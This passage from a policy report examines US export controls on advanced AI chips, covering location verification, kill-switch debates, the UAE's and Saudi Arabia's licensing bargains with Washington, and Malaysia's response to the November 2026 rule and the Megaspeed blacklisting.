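Nvidia set out its position at more length in August 2025. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers. It compares the idea to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. But it accepts optional monitoring software that customers know about, agree to and control, which it distinguishes from a hardware backdoor. The Fleet Intelligence requirement of November 2026 weakens that distinction because neoclouds outside the United States can no longer treat the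 software as optional, although they still know about it.

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law both cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for law enforcement that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Only one commercial phone ever used it. Clipper is a weak argument against pings because it was built to let the government read messages, while a ping returns only a signed number. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a flaw that let users get around the government's access while keeping the encryption. That flaw is a better argument that smugglers will defeat a location check than that spies will exploit one.

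The public argument over whether chips can be tracked is nearly finished. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. Representative Foster's account that Nvidia privately called tracking feasible still got attention in November 2026 because it seemed to go beyond the company's public position. The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of software engineers built a prototype on an H100 in a few weeks.

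Foster's next proposal gives buyers a better reason to worry. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the planned legislation would cover tracking and stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act included the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A government that refused to renew such a licence could idle a foreign data centre without sending any shutdown signal.

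Researchers have proposed chip controls that need no network connection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes a 2024 RAND report in which each licence allows a chip a fixed amount of processing before the owner has to renew it. If each licence covered 90 days of normal use and Washington refused renewals during a dispute, the buyer country's chips would stop after at most three months of normal use.

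Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it bans kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but this overstates the clause, which only limits what the Act itself orders the Commerce Department to do. The group argues more convincingly that ping software doesn't need to control what the chip does, so a chip moved to Shenzhen would keep running as before. A buyer can therefore accept location checks without accepting a kill switch, as long as nobody adds one later.

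Firmware updates are the obvious way to add a remote shutdown. Nvidia's chips accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the US government could in principle order Nvidia to disable them through a routine update. A buyer can refuse updates, but then security flaws go unfixed. Buyers of Ascend chips face the same problem with Huawei and the Chinese government.

Two design changes would reduce this risk. The first is to let the buyer's engineers read the software's code, compile it themselves and use remote attestation to confirm that the chips are running that exact version, although this would not reveal a switch hidden in the silicon. The second is to require both the manufacturer and the buyer to sign every update. The buyer could then block a hostile update, but it could also block a repair to the location check, in which case the US government would have to respond by withholding the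 next shipment.

Buyers can share control over updates, but the secret key that identifies each chip has to stay locked inside it. A buyer that could copy the key could put it on an ordinary server in Johor and answer location pings from there while the chip worked in China.

### Data and foreign jurisdiction

A channel from a national data centre to a foreign server raises the fear that it will carry more than location data. If each of a site's 20,000 chips sent one 100-byte reply a day, the site would send 2 megabytes a day. Even if all of that were secretly stolen data, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take nearly 700 years. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, so it would fit in a single reply.

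The operator can close most of this gap with a gateway that lets only the landmark's random number in and only the signature out. Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, so no data can be hidden in the signature. The gateway might add a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip, which would add only 10 kilometres to the radius of the fibre circle.

Who keeps the results is a harder problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Rehman found the same optional power in the bill's March 2026 text and proposes making it compulsory. The March text also requires a report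 to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A foreign buyer's data could therefore end up in US government records.

A third party could run the checks instead. It would collect the times, calculate the distances and tell Washington only whether the chips had passed. CNAS's version is already similar, since its software would let the owner prove that a chip is *not* in China. The third party could be a company in a country that both sides trust, or an international body, although nobody has yet set one up for AI chips. The host government could also run its own landmark and receive every result that Washington receives. But it could not run the only landmark, because a dishonest operator could falsify the times.

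Independent verification does not remove American jurisdiction. The chips stay under US export law after the sale, and the US government can still punish a buyer on other grounds.

Past secrecy makes the assurances harder to believe. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (August 2025) quoted a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. These were law enforcement devices, unrelated to the chips' own functions. But a buyer that has inspected the official location software might still reasonably wonder whether the shipment contains anything undisclosed.

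Apart from China's, most public objections to chip tracking come from people speaking on buyers' behalf. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that concerns about data sovereignty could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, but names no country or customer that has said so. American trade associations make similar predictions. *Foster Bill*, an article in the French AI trade publication ActuIA, calls tracking a significant obstacle to technological sovereignty for all countries. These groups may be right about buyers, and American sellers do hear from their customers, but sellers also have their own reasons to oppose the bill.

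### Unequal treatment

Under the Chip Security Act, an American cloud provider in Johor could probably vouch for its own chips, while a locally owned data centre next door would have to accept location pings or inspections. A Malaysian minister would find that difference hard to defend in parliament, even if the burden were small.

Applying the same rule to every company would answer this objection better than any technical change. The US Commerce Department could require the same location check at every site in a country, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. This would cost little, because the check needs only software and some servers at known locations to exchange pings with the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, of 100 to 500 new servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each.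 The whole network would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. American cloud companies would presumably resist, since they would lose an advantage over local competitors.

The US government could go further and run the software in American data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law considers this dangerous because a flaw in the mechanism would then expose American systems too. That shared exposure might reassure a foreign buyer, since the US government would be unlikely to leave a weakness in code that its own agencies run.

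### Ties with China

A government that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing objects to a demand that its companies turn away Chinese customers, because it sees this as a foreign decision about whom they may serve. Engineers cannot remove this objection, since better software would only make the limit easier to enforce.

Washington can narrow the limit on Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule exempts small Chinese tenants and recommender systems, and it requires a licence for larger customers rather than banning them. A neutral government would more easily accept a list of named companies with military links than a test based on where the customer is headquartered, although shell companies could also evade a list more easily. The broad limit is harder to justify because BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider licences for H200 sales to China itself. A host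 government can fairly ask why its data centres should be suspect for renting out similar chips.

### Faster licences in return

The bill's sponsors present location checks as a way for partner countries to get more chips. The July 2025 draft says the mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments". AI Frontiers suggests location checks could also ease sales to "swing states" that stay on good terms with both the United States and China.

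Getting a licence sooner could be worth much more to a buyer than the checks cost to run. In the invented example, the deal with conditions was worth $1 billion to the buyer. If each year of delay reduces that value by a tenth, a licence that arrives six months earlier is worth about $50 million, several times the annual cost of the worldwide landmark network. The buyer would then accept the checks unless it objected very strongly to the intrusion itself.

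However, the promise is vague. The line about larger shipments is in a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion. The same draft mentions faster licensing only as something Commerce might develop for chips with enhanced mechanisms, so a buyer would have to accept the checks with no guarantee of the benefit. BIS is also short of staff. A firm deadline for decisions on sites that pass their checks would be a much better offer.

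Most Indian companies can already import advanced chips without a licence, so faster licensing would not benefit them. Washington would have to offer them something else, such as a guarantee against future quotas.

### Which conditions are acceptable by design

Sales reporting and physical security should be acceptable almost anywhere, because they reveal little and protect the buyer's property. Audits should be too, if they happen at an agreed time, local officials are present, and the inspector examines only the chips, not the tenants' work.

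Location verification could also be acceptable, but only if the buyer's engineers could read the code and filter the traffic, an independent verifier reported only passes and failures, and American-owned sites in the same country faced the same test. Occasional checks would be better than constant ones. The Chip Security Act leaves nearly all of these choices to the Commerce Department, so a buyer asked to approve "location verification" today would not know which version it would get.

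Whether buyers accept limits on Chinese customers depends much more on politics than on how the limits are designed. Buyers might tolerate workload reports that covered only the size of very large jobs and who owns the customers running them, but any government that puts its own data on the chips would probably reject more detailed reports.

No design for remote disabling satisfies both sides. If the US government can disable the chips on its own, the buyer's data centre depends on American goodwill for as long as the chips last. If the buyer must also approve, stolen chips could still be disabled, but the US could not use the switch against the buyer in a dispute.

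## How did the Gulf states respond to US terms?

The United Arab Emirates has probably accepted more conditions on US chips than any other buyer. Its leading AI company, G42, gave up Huawei equipment, let an American company audit it, and offered to show US officials where its chips are and how it uses them. Saudi Arabia has conceded less in public, and its companies still need licences that the UAE government and a few named companies no longer need.

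### G42's break with China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a concession by G42 is close to a concession by the state.

| Date | What Washington wanted | What the UAE or G42 conceded | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | A break with Chinese companies | An end to Huawei purchases and the sale of Chinese holdings | No chip licence yet |
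| April 2024 | Checks on how G42 uses US technology | A board seat and audit rights for Microsoft, and binding assurances | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2025 | US security standards and investment in America | Agreement to both | A plan for a 5-gigawatt campus and up to 500,000 chips a year |
| October 2025 | Reciprocal investment in America | Agreement to invest | Licences for American companies in the UAE, but not for G42 |
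| November 2025 | Security and reporting duties | Agreement to duties that are mostly unpublished | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | Matching investment, and a G42 that is a US company | A renewed investment pledge, with G42's ownership undecided | Chips without a licence, in G42's case until April 2027 |

In 2023 Huawei was still supplying G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023). A month later Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, still urged the Biden administration to consider restrictions on G42 because of its ties to Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI (The Washington Times, 2024). In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that G42 had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner,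 ByteDance.

These steps brought G42 an American investor long before they brought it chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on the board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 also moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft the right to audit how it used the technology. The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed by the two companies with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The full text is not public.

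Microsoft had conflicting incentives as G42's inspector. As a shareholder, it would profit if G42 received more chips, which gave it a reason to overlook small breaches, but a serious breach would have damaged its standing in Washington. The UAE probably found an inspector with a financial interest in G42's success easier to accept than a team from the Commerce Department.

### Six months without licences

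The US and UAE governments signed a wider AI cooperation agreement in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. They reached a larger deal in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced a 1-gigawatt data centre as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that would meet "robust US security standards". G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

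Under the same partnership, the UAE may import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year from 2025 to 2027, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), which reposts a report by the Gulf business publication AGBI. That is enough for about one gigawatt of computing a year. In return, the UAE agreed to security rules and to invest in American data centres. It has also made a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

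Two months after Trump's trip, the Commerce Department had not approved the shipments behind the Gulf deals, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. American lawmakers still wanted safeguards over G42 before any more agreements went ahead (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). Trump's officials disagreed. Some wanted to move quickly so that Huawei could not win customers early and ship them larger volumes later. Others, in effect applying the outside option principle, thought Nvidia's dominance allowed Washington to demand stronger security, and they pointed out that Huawei was offering foreign customers only a few thousand older chips.

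G42 looked for other suppliers during the wait, but they were American chipmakers, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Buying from them would therefore not have avoided US export controls.

In October 2025 the United States approved the first chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* called this a setback for the UAE's hopes of owning and exporting AI products. On those terms, the UAE could have filled much of its campus with American-owned chips. G42 instead kept pressing for chips of its own and argued that its security was good enough to keep them out of China. G42 got its licence a month later.

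### What the November 2025 licences require

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. An order of that size is worth about $1 billion, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. It is 7% of the number of chips per year in the UAE's agreement.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that both companies must meet. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may still have been open when the department announced the approvals. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish the requirements so that data-centre operators and other governments would know what to build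 for.

G42 has described its side in more detail. In its statement on the approval, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, it said the chips would operate inside its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules that it developed with the two governments. G42 lists the main controls:

- limits on who can enter the site or log in to the machines;
- screening of staff;
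- continuous monitoring and logs;
- separation of the regulated systems from other systems.

The controls draw on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security measures. UAE Preferred, which promotes business ties between the US and the UAE, also lists regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. These are all duties for the operator and its staff, and none requires a device or special firmware in the chip.

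Much remains secret, including who carries out the audits, how often they happen, which customers G42 must refuse and what penalties it would face for a breach. Humain has disclosed even less about its terms. The licences could contain an unannounced location check.

### G42's offer to track its chips

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan that goes well beyond those controls. It intends to build a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where its US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans to use cryptography to track its clusters' work down to individual tokens.

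Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee as a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. But G42 had an interest in volunteering, since it had permission to buy 35,000 chips and the UAE's agreement allowed for hundreds of thousands more that still needed approval.

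It is unclear how much of the system exists. After officials from both countries met on 26 March, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, in a statement reproduced by UAE Preferred. The embassy later described a pilot in which cryptography tracks every token and workload, but nobody has published test results.

G42 has not explained how it would verify a chip's location either. The plan would include a hardware-enabled safeguard if each chip signed its replies to a landmark server, but not if G42 relied on an inventory and visits by inspectors. Even so, the plan is the closest any large foreign buyer has publicly come to accepting a safeguard in the chip.

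The tracking of workloads is more surprising than the location check, because G42, which the UAE's national security adviser chairs, has offered something close to the detailed reports that governments have good reason to reject. The offer may be less intrusive than it sounds, since American officials would learn little about anyone's work if G42 sent them only a token count and an assurance that every customer was authorised. They would learn a lot if they could search the records themselves, and G42 has not said publicly which kind of access it means.

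The Emirati state can also keep its most sensitive work out of G42's tracking scheme. Since July 2026, its ministries and armed forces have been able to buy advanced chips directly without a licence, and the rule that allows this does not require them to join the scheme.

### The Iran war and the July 2026 exemption

The US and UAE governments grew closer during the US war with Iran in 2026. When a reporter asked about the war in March, Helberg said it made the joint AI group's work "even more meaningful", according to The National (2026). At the meeting that month, the UAE stood by its investment pledge. Its officials said they wanted closer alignment with American technology and standards while "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". The US promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

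In May 2026, a year after the campus agreement, the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. He said the UAE was "not hedging" in its commitment to American technology.

The greatest change came on 10 July, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from two lists of countries of concern to a list of close partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also notes that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic data-centre investment with investment in the United States. According to TNW, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began. Press accounts such as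 The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the new access as a reward.

Some coverage suggested that the UAE no longer needed licences at all. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out that this is wrong, since the exceptions cover only recipients that BIS has approved by name. The text of the rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), treats buyers of advanced chips as follows:

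| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| Eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence, with a favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS approves them by name |

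A company that asks to join the approved list should get a decision within 30 days. Companies on the list are still subject to BIS's separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users, and to the November 2026 rule's limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval, but it does not define the phrase. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42's executives had held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

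The deadline gives the United States some of the leverage that a remote shutdown would provide, without putting anything in the hardware. Chips that G42 already owns would keep running after April 2027, but the company would lose its right to receive new ones without a licence. That is a serious threat because its campus needs deliveries over several years.

The war has made the campus less safe. TNW reports that Iran has threatened the $30 billion Stargate site, but construction has continued. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a plan to open 200 megawatts in 2026, and the embassy's newer figure is 500 megawatts. At the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 500 megawatts would take about 250,000 chips. G42's original licence covers a small part of them, so the campus depends on chips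 that American partners import or that G42 has bought since July. The number delivered is not public.

An enemy with access to G42's tracking system could also use its live record of which clusters are running, and where, to choose targets and see what it had hit. The UAE therefore has a stronger reason than most buyers to restrict who can see that record.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, has pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. Washington wanted the same separation from China that it had demanded of G42, but Humain had less to give up because it was new. A separate Saudi AI fund had said it would divest from China if the United States asked.

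These promises did not bind the rest of the kingdom. In July 2025 the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority was talking with Huawei about buying Ascend chips, and one person familiar with the talks said they were at an advanced stage. Huawei had not completed any of its proposed Gulf sales by then.

In November 2025, Humain nevertheless received the same authorisation as G42, which had spent two years proving its separation from China. The US seems to have required that separation only of the company that would own the chips, not of its whole country. A government can accept this much more easily, because it can put its American chips in one company and keep its Chinese contracts in others.

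Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that a tracker run by the American-funded broadcaster MBN lists dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI for Arabic writing and speech. Alibaba Cloud works on smart-city projects there, and SenseTime, a facial recognition company from Hong Kong, supplied AI for the Riyadh Season festival. In 2023 Baidu signed partnerships with Saudi and Emirati companies on cloud computing and self-driving cars.

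Saudi Arabia's largest AI contract with a Chinese firm, among those with a published value, is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime from 2022. Most of the work under these contracts is in surveillance and city services, which need far fewer chips than training a large model. A Chinese firm can run a traffic-camera system in Riyadh without using Humain's Nvidia chips, so the contracts do not show that Saudi Arabia has a substitute for those chips. However, they keep Chinese engineers and software in place, which would make it easier to buy Huawei's Ascend chips later.

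On the day of the November authorisation, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the number authorised. It also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Since then, Humain has grown in much smaller steps. Its first Nvidia shipment had arrived by February 2026, according to AGBI. By the end of August, systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving its customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

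In October Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 more GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of computing, starting in late 2026. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The US government is less worried about a Saudi data centre with an American tenant than about one that is looking for customers. The companies have not said whether the 2025 licence covers these GPUs or they need a new one.

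Humain's borrowing suggests that it expects many more US chip approvals. In November 2026 it signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million will pay for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts, while up to $373 million will pay for substations and power lines sized for a gigawatt, about 40 times what those GPUs need. If Washington later withholds licences, much of that capacity could go unused. But the power lines would also work with Huawei's chips, so the investment does not permanently tie Saudi Arabia to American suppliers.

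Saudi Arabia did not receive the upgrade the UAE got in July and remains on the missile-proliferation list, so BIS still controls Humain's chip supply through individual licences. UAE Preferred reports that Qatar has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. The UAE joined in January 2026. Membership alone does not show which chip conditions Qatari companies have accepted, and there is no comparable case in Kuwait.

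### Weak rival or strong friendship?

The Gulf states may have accepted these terms because Huawei had little to offer them. Huawei was offering Ascend 910B chips in 2025, and 3,000 of them would have had the computing power of about 1,200 H100s, around 1% of what G42's November licence covered. Parties in the UAE showed no interest in Huawei's offer. In 2023, G42 had also promised to drop Huawei, at a time when it had no Chinese source of AI chips on the scale it wanted. If so, the two countries would become more demanding if Huawei could deliver 100,000 good chips.

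The Gulf states may instead have wanted American protection and a place in the American economy, with chips as one part of the exchange. The UAE's concessions fit this explanation well. It offered investments worth many times the price of its chips while relying on the United States for advanced weapons and help against Iran. A country with those priorities might turn down Huawei even if Huawei had plenty of chips to sell.

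The July 2026 exemption helps to separate the two. The UAE's terms improved greatly even though it had not gained a much better alternative, since Huawei still could not meet demand inside China that year. BIS named military cooperation and investment as the reasons for the exemption. Those may not have been the real reasons, and some officials had argued in 2025 that the threat from Huawei was a reason to approve Gulf sales quickly. But G42 still waited months for a licence despite that argument, whereas the exemption came within months of the war.

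Critics in Congress suspect that the Trump family's business interests influenced the chip approvals. Before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote in a report that the approvals and other decisions that favoured the UAE raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found improper conduct. If the critics are right, the UAE's terms would be a poor guide to what Washington would offer anyone else.

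Both countries probably accepted conditions because the Chinese alternative was weak, but security ties and money better explain why the UAE offered so much and why its terms later improved. Malaysia and Indonesia face the same shortage of Ascend chips as the UAE, but neither has a comparable defence relationship with the US or $1.4 trillion to invest. The Gulf record supports the prediction that large buyers will accept audits, staff screening and limits on Chinese suppliers, but it gives less reason to expect other governments to volunteer for continuous tracking.

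### What the Gulf states won by bargaining

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both won the right to own US chips. In October 2025 Washington was prepared to license only American companies in the UAE, but a month later it licensed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Ownership matters to a government that wants to sell computing power itself and decide who gets it first, within the licence's limits.

The Gulf states won less on volume. The UAE could buy at most 500,000 chips a year, and G42's first licence covered a small fraction of that. Humain's licence covered an even smaller fraction of what it wanted to buy. The UAE then secured faster access through the July exemption and the 30-day limit on new requests.

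There is no public evidence that Washington demanded a safeguard in the chip from either country, so there is no sign that either negotiated one away. That could soon change, because the Chip Security Act would also cover the UAE's licence-free chips, and the Commerce Department could decide to treat G42's tracking system as one of the permitted methods. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement could apply to G42 and Humain sooner if Nvidia counts them as neoclouds. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts after its leadership crisis in November but to pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

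G42 may yet sell a majority stake to American investors to keep its chip supply after April 2027. The UAE would still have the data centres on its soil and a share of the profits, but an American owner would control the company that runs them. This would be a larger concession than a location check. G42 could instead apply to BIS again as an Emirati company, with its audits, its tracking plan and the UAE's war record in its favour.

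## How did Southeast Asian governments and data centres respond?

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had less reason than the Gulf states to negotiate with Washington over AI chips, because until November 2026 most of their companies could import them without a US licence. Malaysia, the region's fastest-growing data-centre hub, has a lot to lose from the change. Two days after the new rule went on public display, its trade minister told data centres to comply. The following week the government advised them to shut out seven companies that the United States had blacklisted. Both steps concern customers and resale, not safeguards in the chip.

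### Malaysia's Ascend announcement

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said a new national AI system would run models such as DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips. This would have been the chips' first deployment outside China. BIS had issued its warning about Ascend chips six days earlier. Teo's office soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, according to *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* (Lim, 2025).

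Huawei's statement does not rule out a planned sale. Malaysian officials may have dropped a real plan to avoid trouble with Washington, or Teo may have announced a deal that did not exist. If the speech was a bluff to get better American terms, withdrawing it within days weakened the bluff. In any case, no chips were delivered, so this is not an example of a buyer leaving American suppliers.

The speech was still useful to people in Washington who wanted looser export controls. The next day, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, shared reports of it to justify repealing the diffusion rule. The administration had announced a week earlier that it would not enforce that rule, so the speech cannot have caused the decision.

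By September 2026, Malaysia was again considering Ascend chips for the $494 million project that would keep sensitive government data in the country. But that project is separate from the commercial data centres in Johor, which have different customers and much more to lose.

### Permits for chips that leave the country

In July 2025, two months after Teo's speech, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. It did so under pressure from Washington to stem the flow of chips to China, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

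The permits cover only physical exports. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Johor without a permit. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The government had acted against smuggling, which does little for the Malaysian economy, but had not restricted the profitable rental business.

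The permits also do little to show whether anyone is smuggling. Without import licences, officials have no ready list of imported chips to compare with those exported. In November 2026, sixteen months after the permits began, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported.

### The trade agreement with Washington

Malaysia promised more in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. In the preamble, published by The American Presidency Project, the two governments seek "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions only cooperation on export controls and investment security.

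The clause on export controls is stronger than that summary suggests. Hector (2025), a Malaysian blog critical of the agreement, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force" in the United States. Malaysia would also have to help restrict its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List. If "in force" includes later American rules, Malaysia has agreed to follow controls it had no part in writing. The United States might then argue that the clause covers a future requirement to verify where exported chips are. Malaysia could reply that aligning its export controls does not mean accepting an American device on its territory.

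Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, defended the deal in parliament. According to a press report that BRICS Info reposted, Zafrul said that the neighbouring Article 5.1 does not oblige Malaysia to adopt Washington's policies, because the text contains "guardrails". As in the Gulf, export controls were one part of a much larger deal. Zafrul also called the deal the best possible outcome for a trading nation facing its biggest trading partner. Malaysia exported RM200 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, and the American tariff on them had reached 25% before the two sides agreed on 19%.

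The agreement's status is doubtful on both sides. In July 2026 the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess it and consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026), so Article 5.2 may not bind Malaysia yet. The United States has imposed a 10% tariff over forced labour, and on 25 November proposed up to 18% more over excess production. Johari told parliament that the total could reach 28%, above the agreement's 19% ceiling, as Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports.

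Malaysia has until the first quarter of 2027 to argue against the increase. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Washington is considering a rate of up to 25%, instead of 18%, if it finds the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Those commitments reportedly include export controls, so a dispute over chips could become expensive. If the extra nine percentage points applied to all RM200 billion of exports, the added duties would be RM18 billion a year, about nine times the budget of the national AI project. Many goods may be exempt and American importers would bear part of the cost, but a cabinet weighing Ascend chips against good relations with Washington has to consider sums of this size.

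The tariff dispute also gives Malaysia a reason to distrust American assurances. If Washington can exceed a tariff ceiling a year after agreeing to it, Malaysia has less reason to believe a promise that location checks will never be used as a kill switch.

### From "no evidence" to an advisory in two weeks

The November rule reached Malaysia in the middle of a scandal. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was under American investigation over whether it had helped to get Nvidia chips to Chinese users. In early November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after the disclosure of an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed officer whom press reports describe as a suspected Chinese spy. Megaspeed denies breaking export controls. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centres, and the Malaysian government's position on it changed quickly:

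| Date in November 2026 | What Malaysia's government said |
|---|---|
| 10 | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, because there is no credible evidence or formal foreign request |
| 12 | There are no plans to investigate, but a law to monitor data centres is under consideration |
| 13 | Nobody has cleared Speedmatrix, and officials are checking for re-exports |
| 18 | Data centres should comply with the new US rule, and any claim of re-exports needs evidence |
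| 24 | Data centres should not host or serve the blacklisted companies |

On 12 November Johari could not see what law the government would use to investigate a company that had bought chips for its own data centres. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to a later Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The main change in between was American pressure, since Johari said Malaysia had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports. He wanted to know who had re-exported chips and to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

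Johari told Reuters that operators should comply with the rule because chips are strategic assets, and that it would give investors "clear direction". The ministry asked the US embassy and American trade officials to clarify how licensing would work and what data centres may provide to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Malaysian government will inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington answers.

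The question about third parties matters more to Malaysia because it concerns the Chinese tenants. Asking for clarification can also be a polite way to seek a narrower reading of a rule, and BIS is still accepting comments. But Johari did not publicly threaten to buy from Huawei if Washington refused. Malaysia treated the rule as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and asked what its terms meant.

### The seven blacklisted companies

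On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Malaysian ministry said the same day that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would tell every data-centre operator in the country about the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*).

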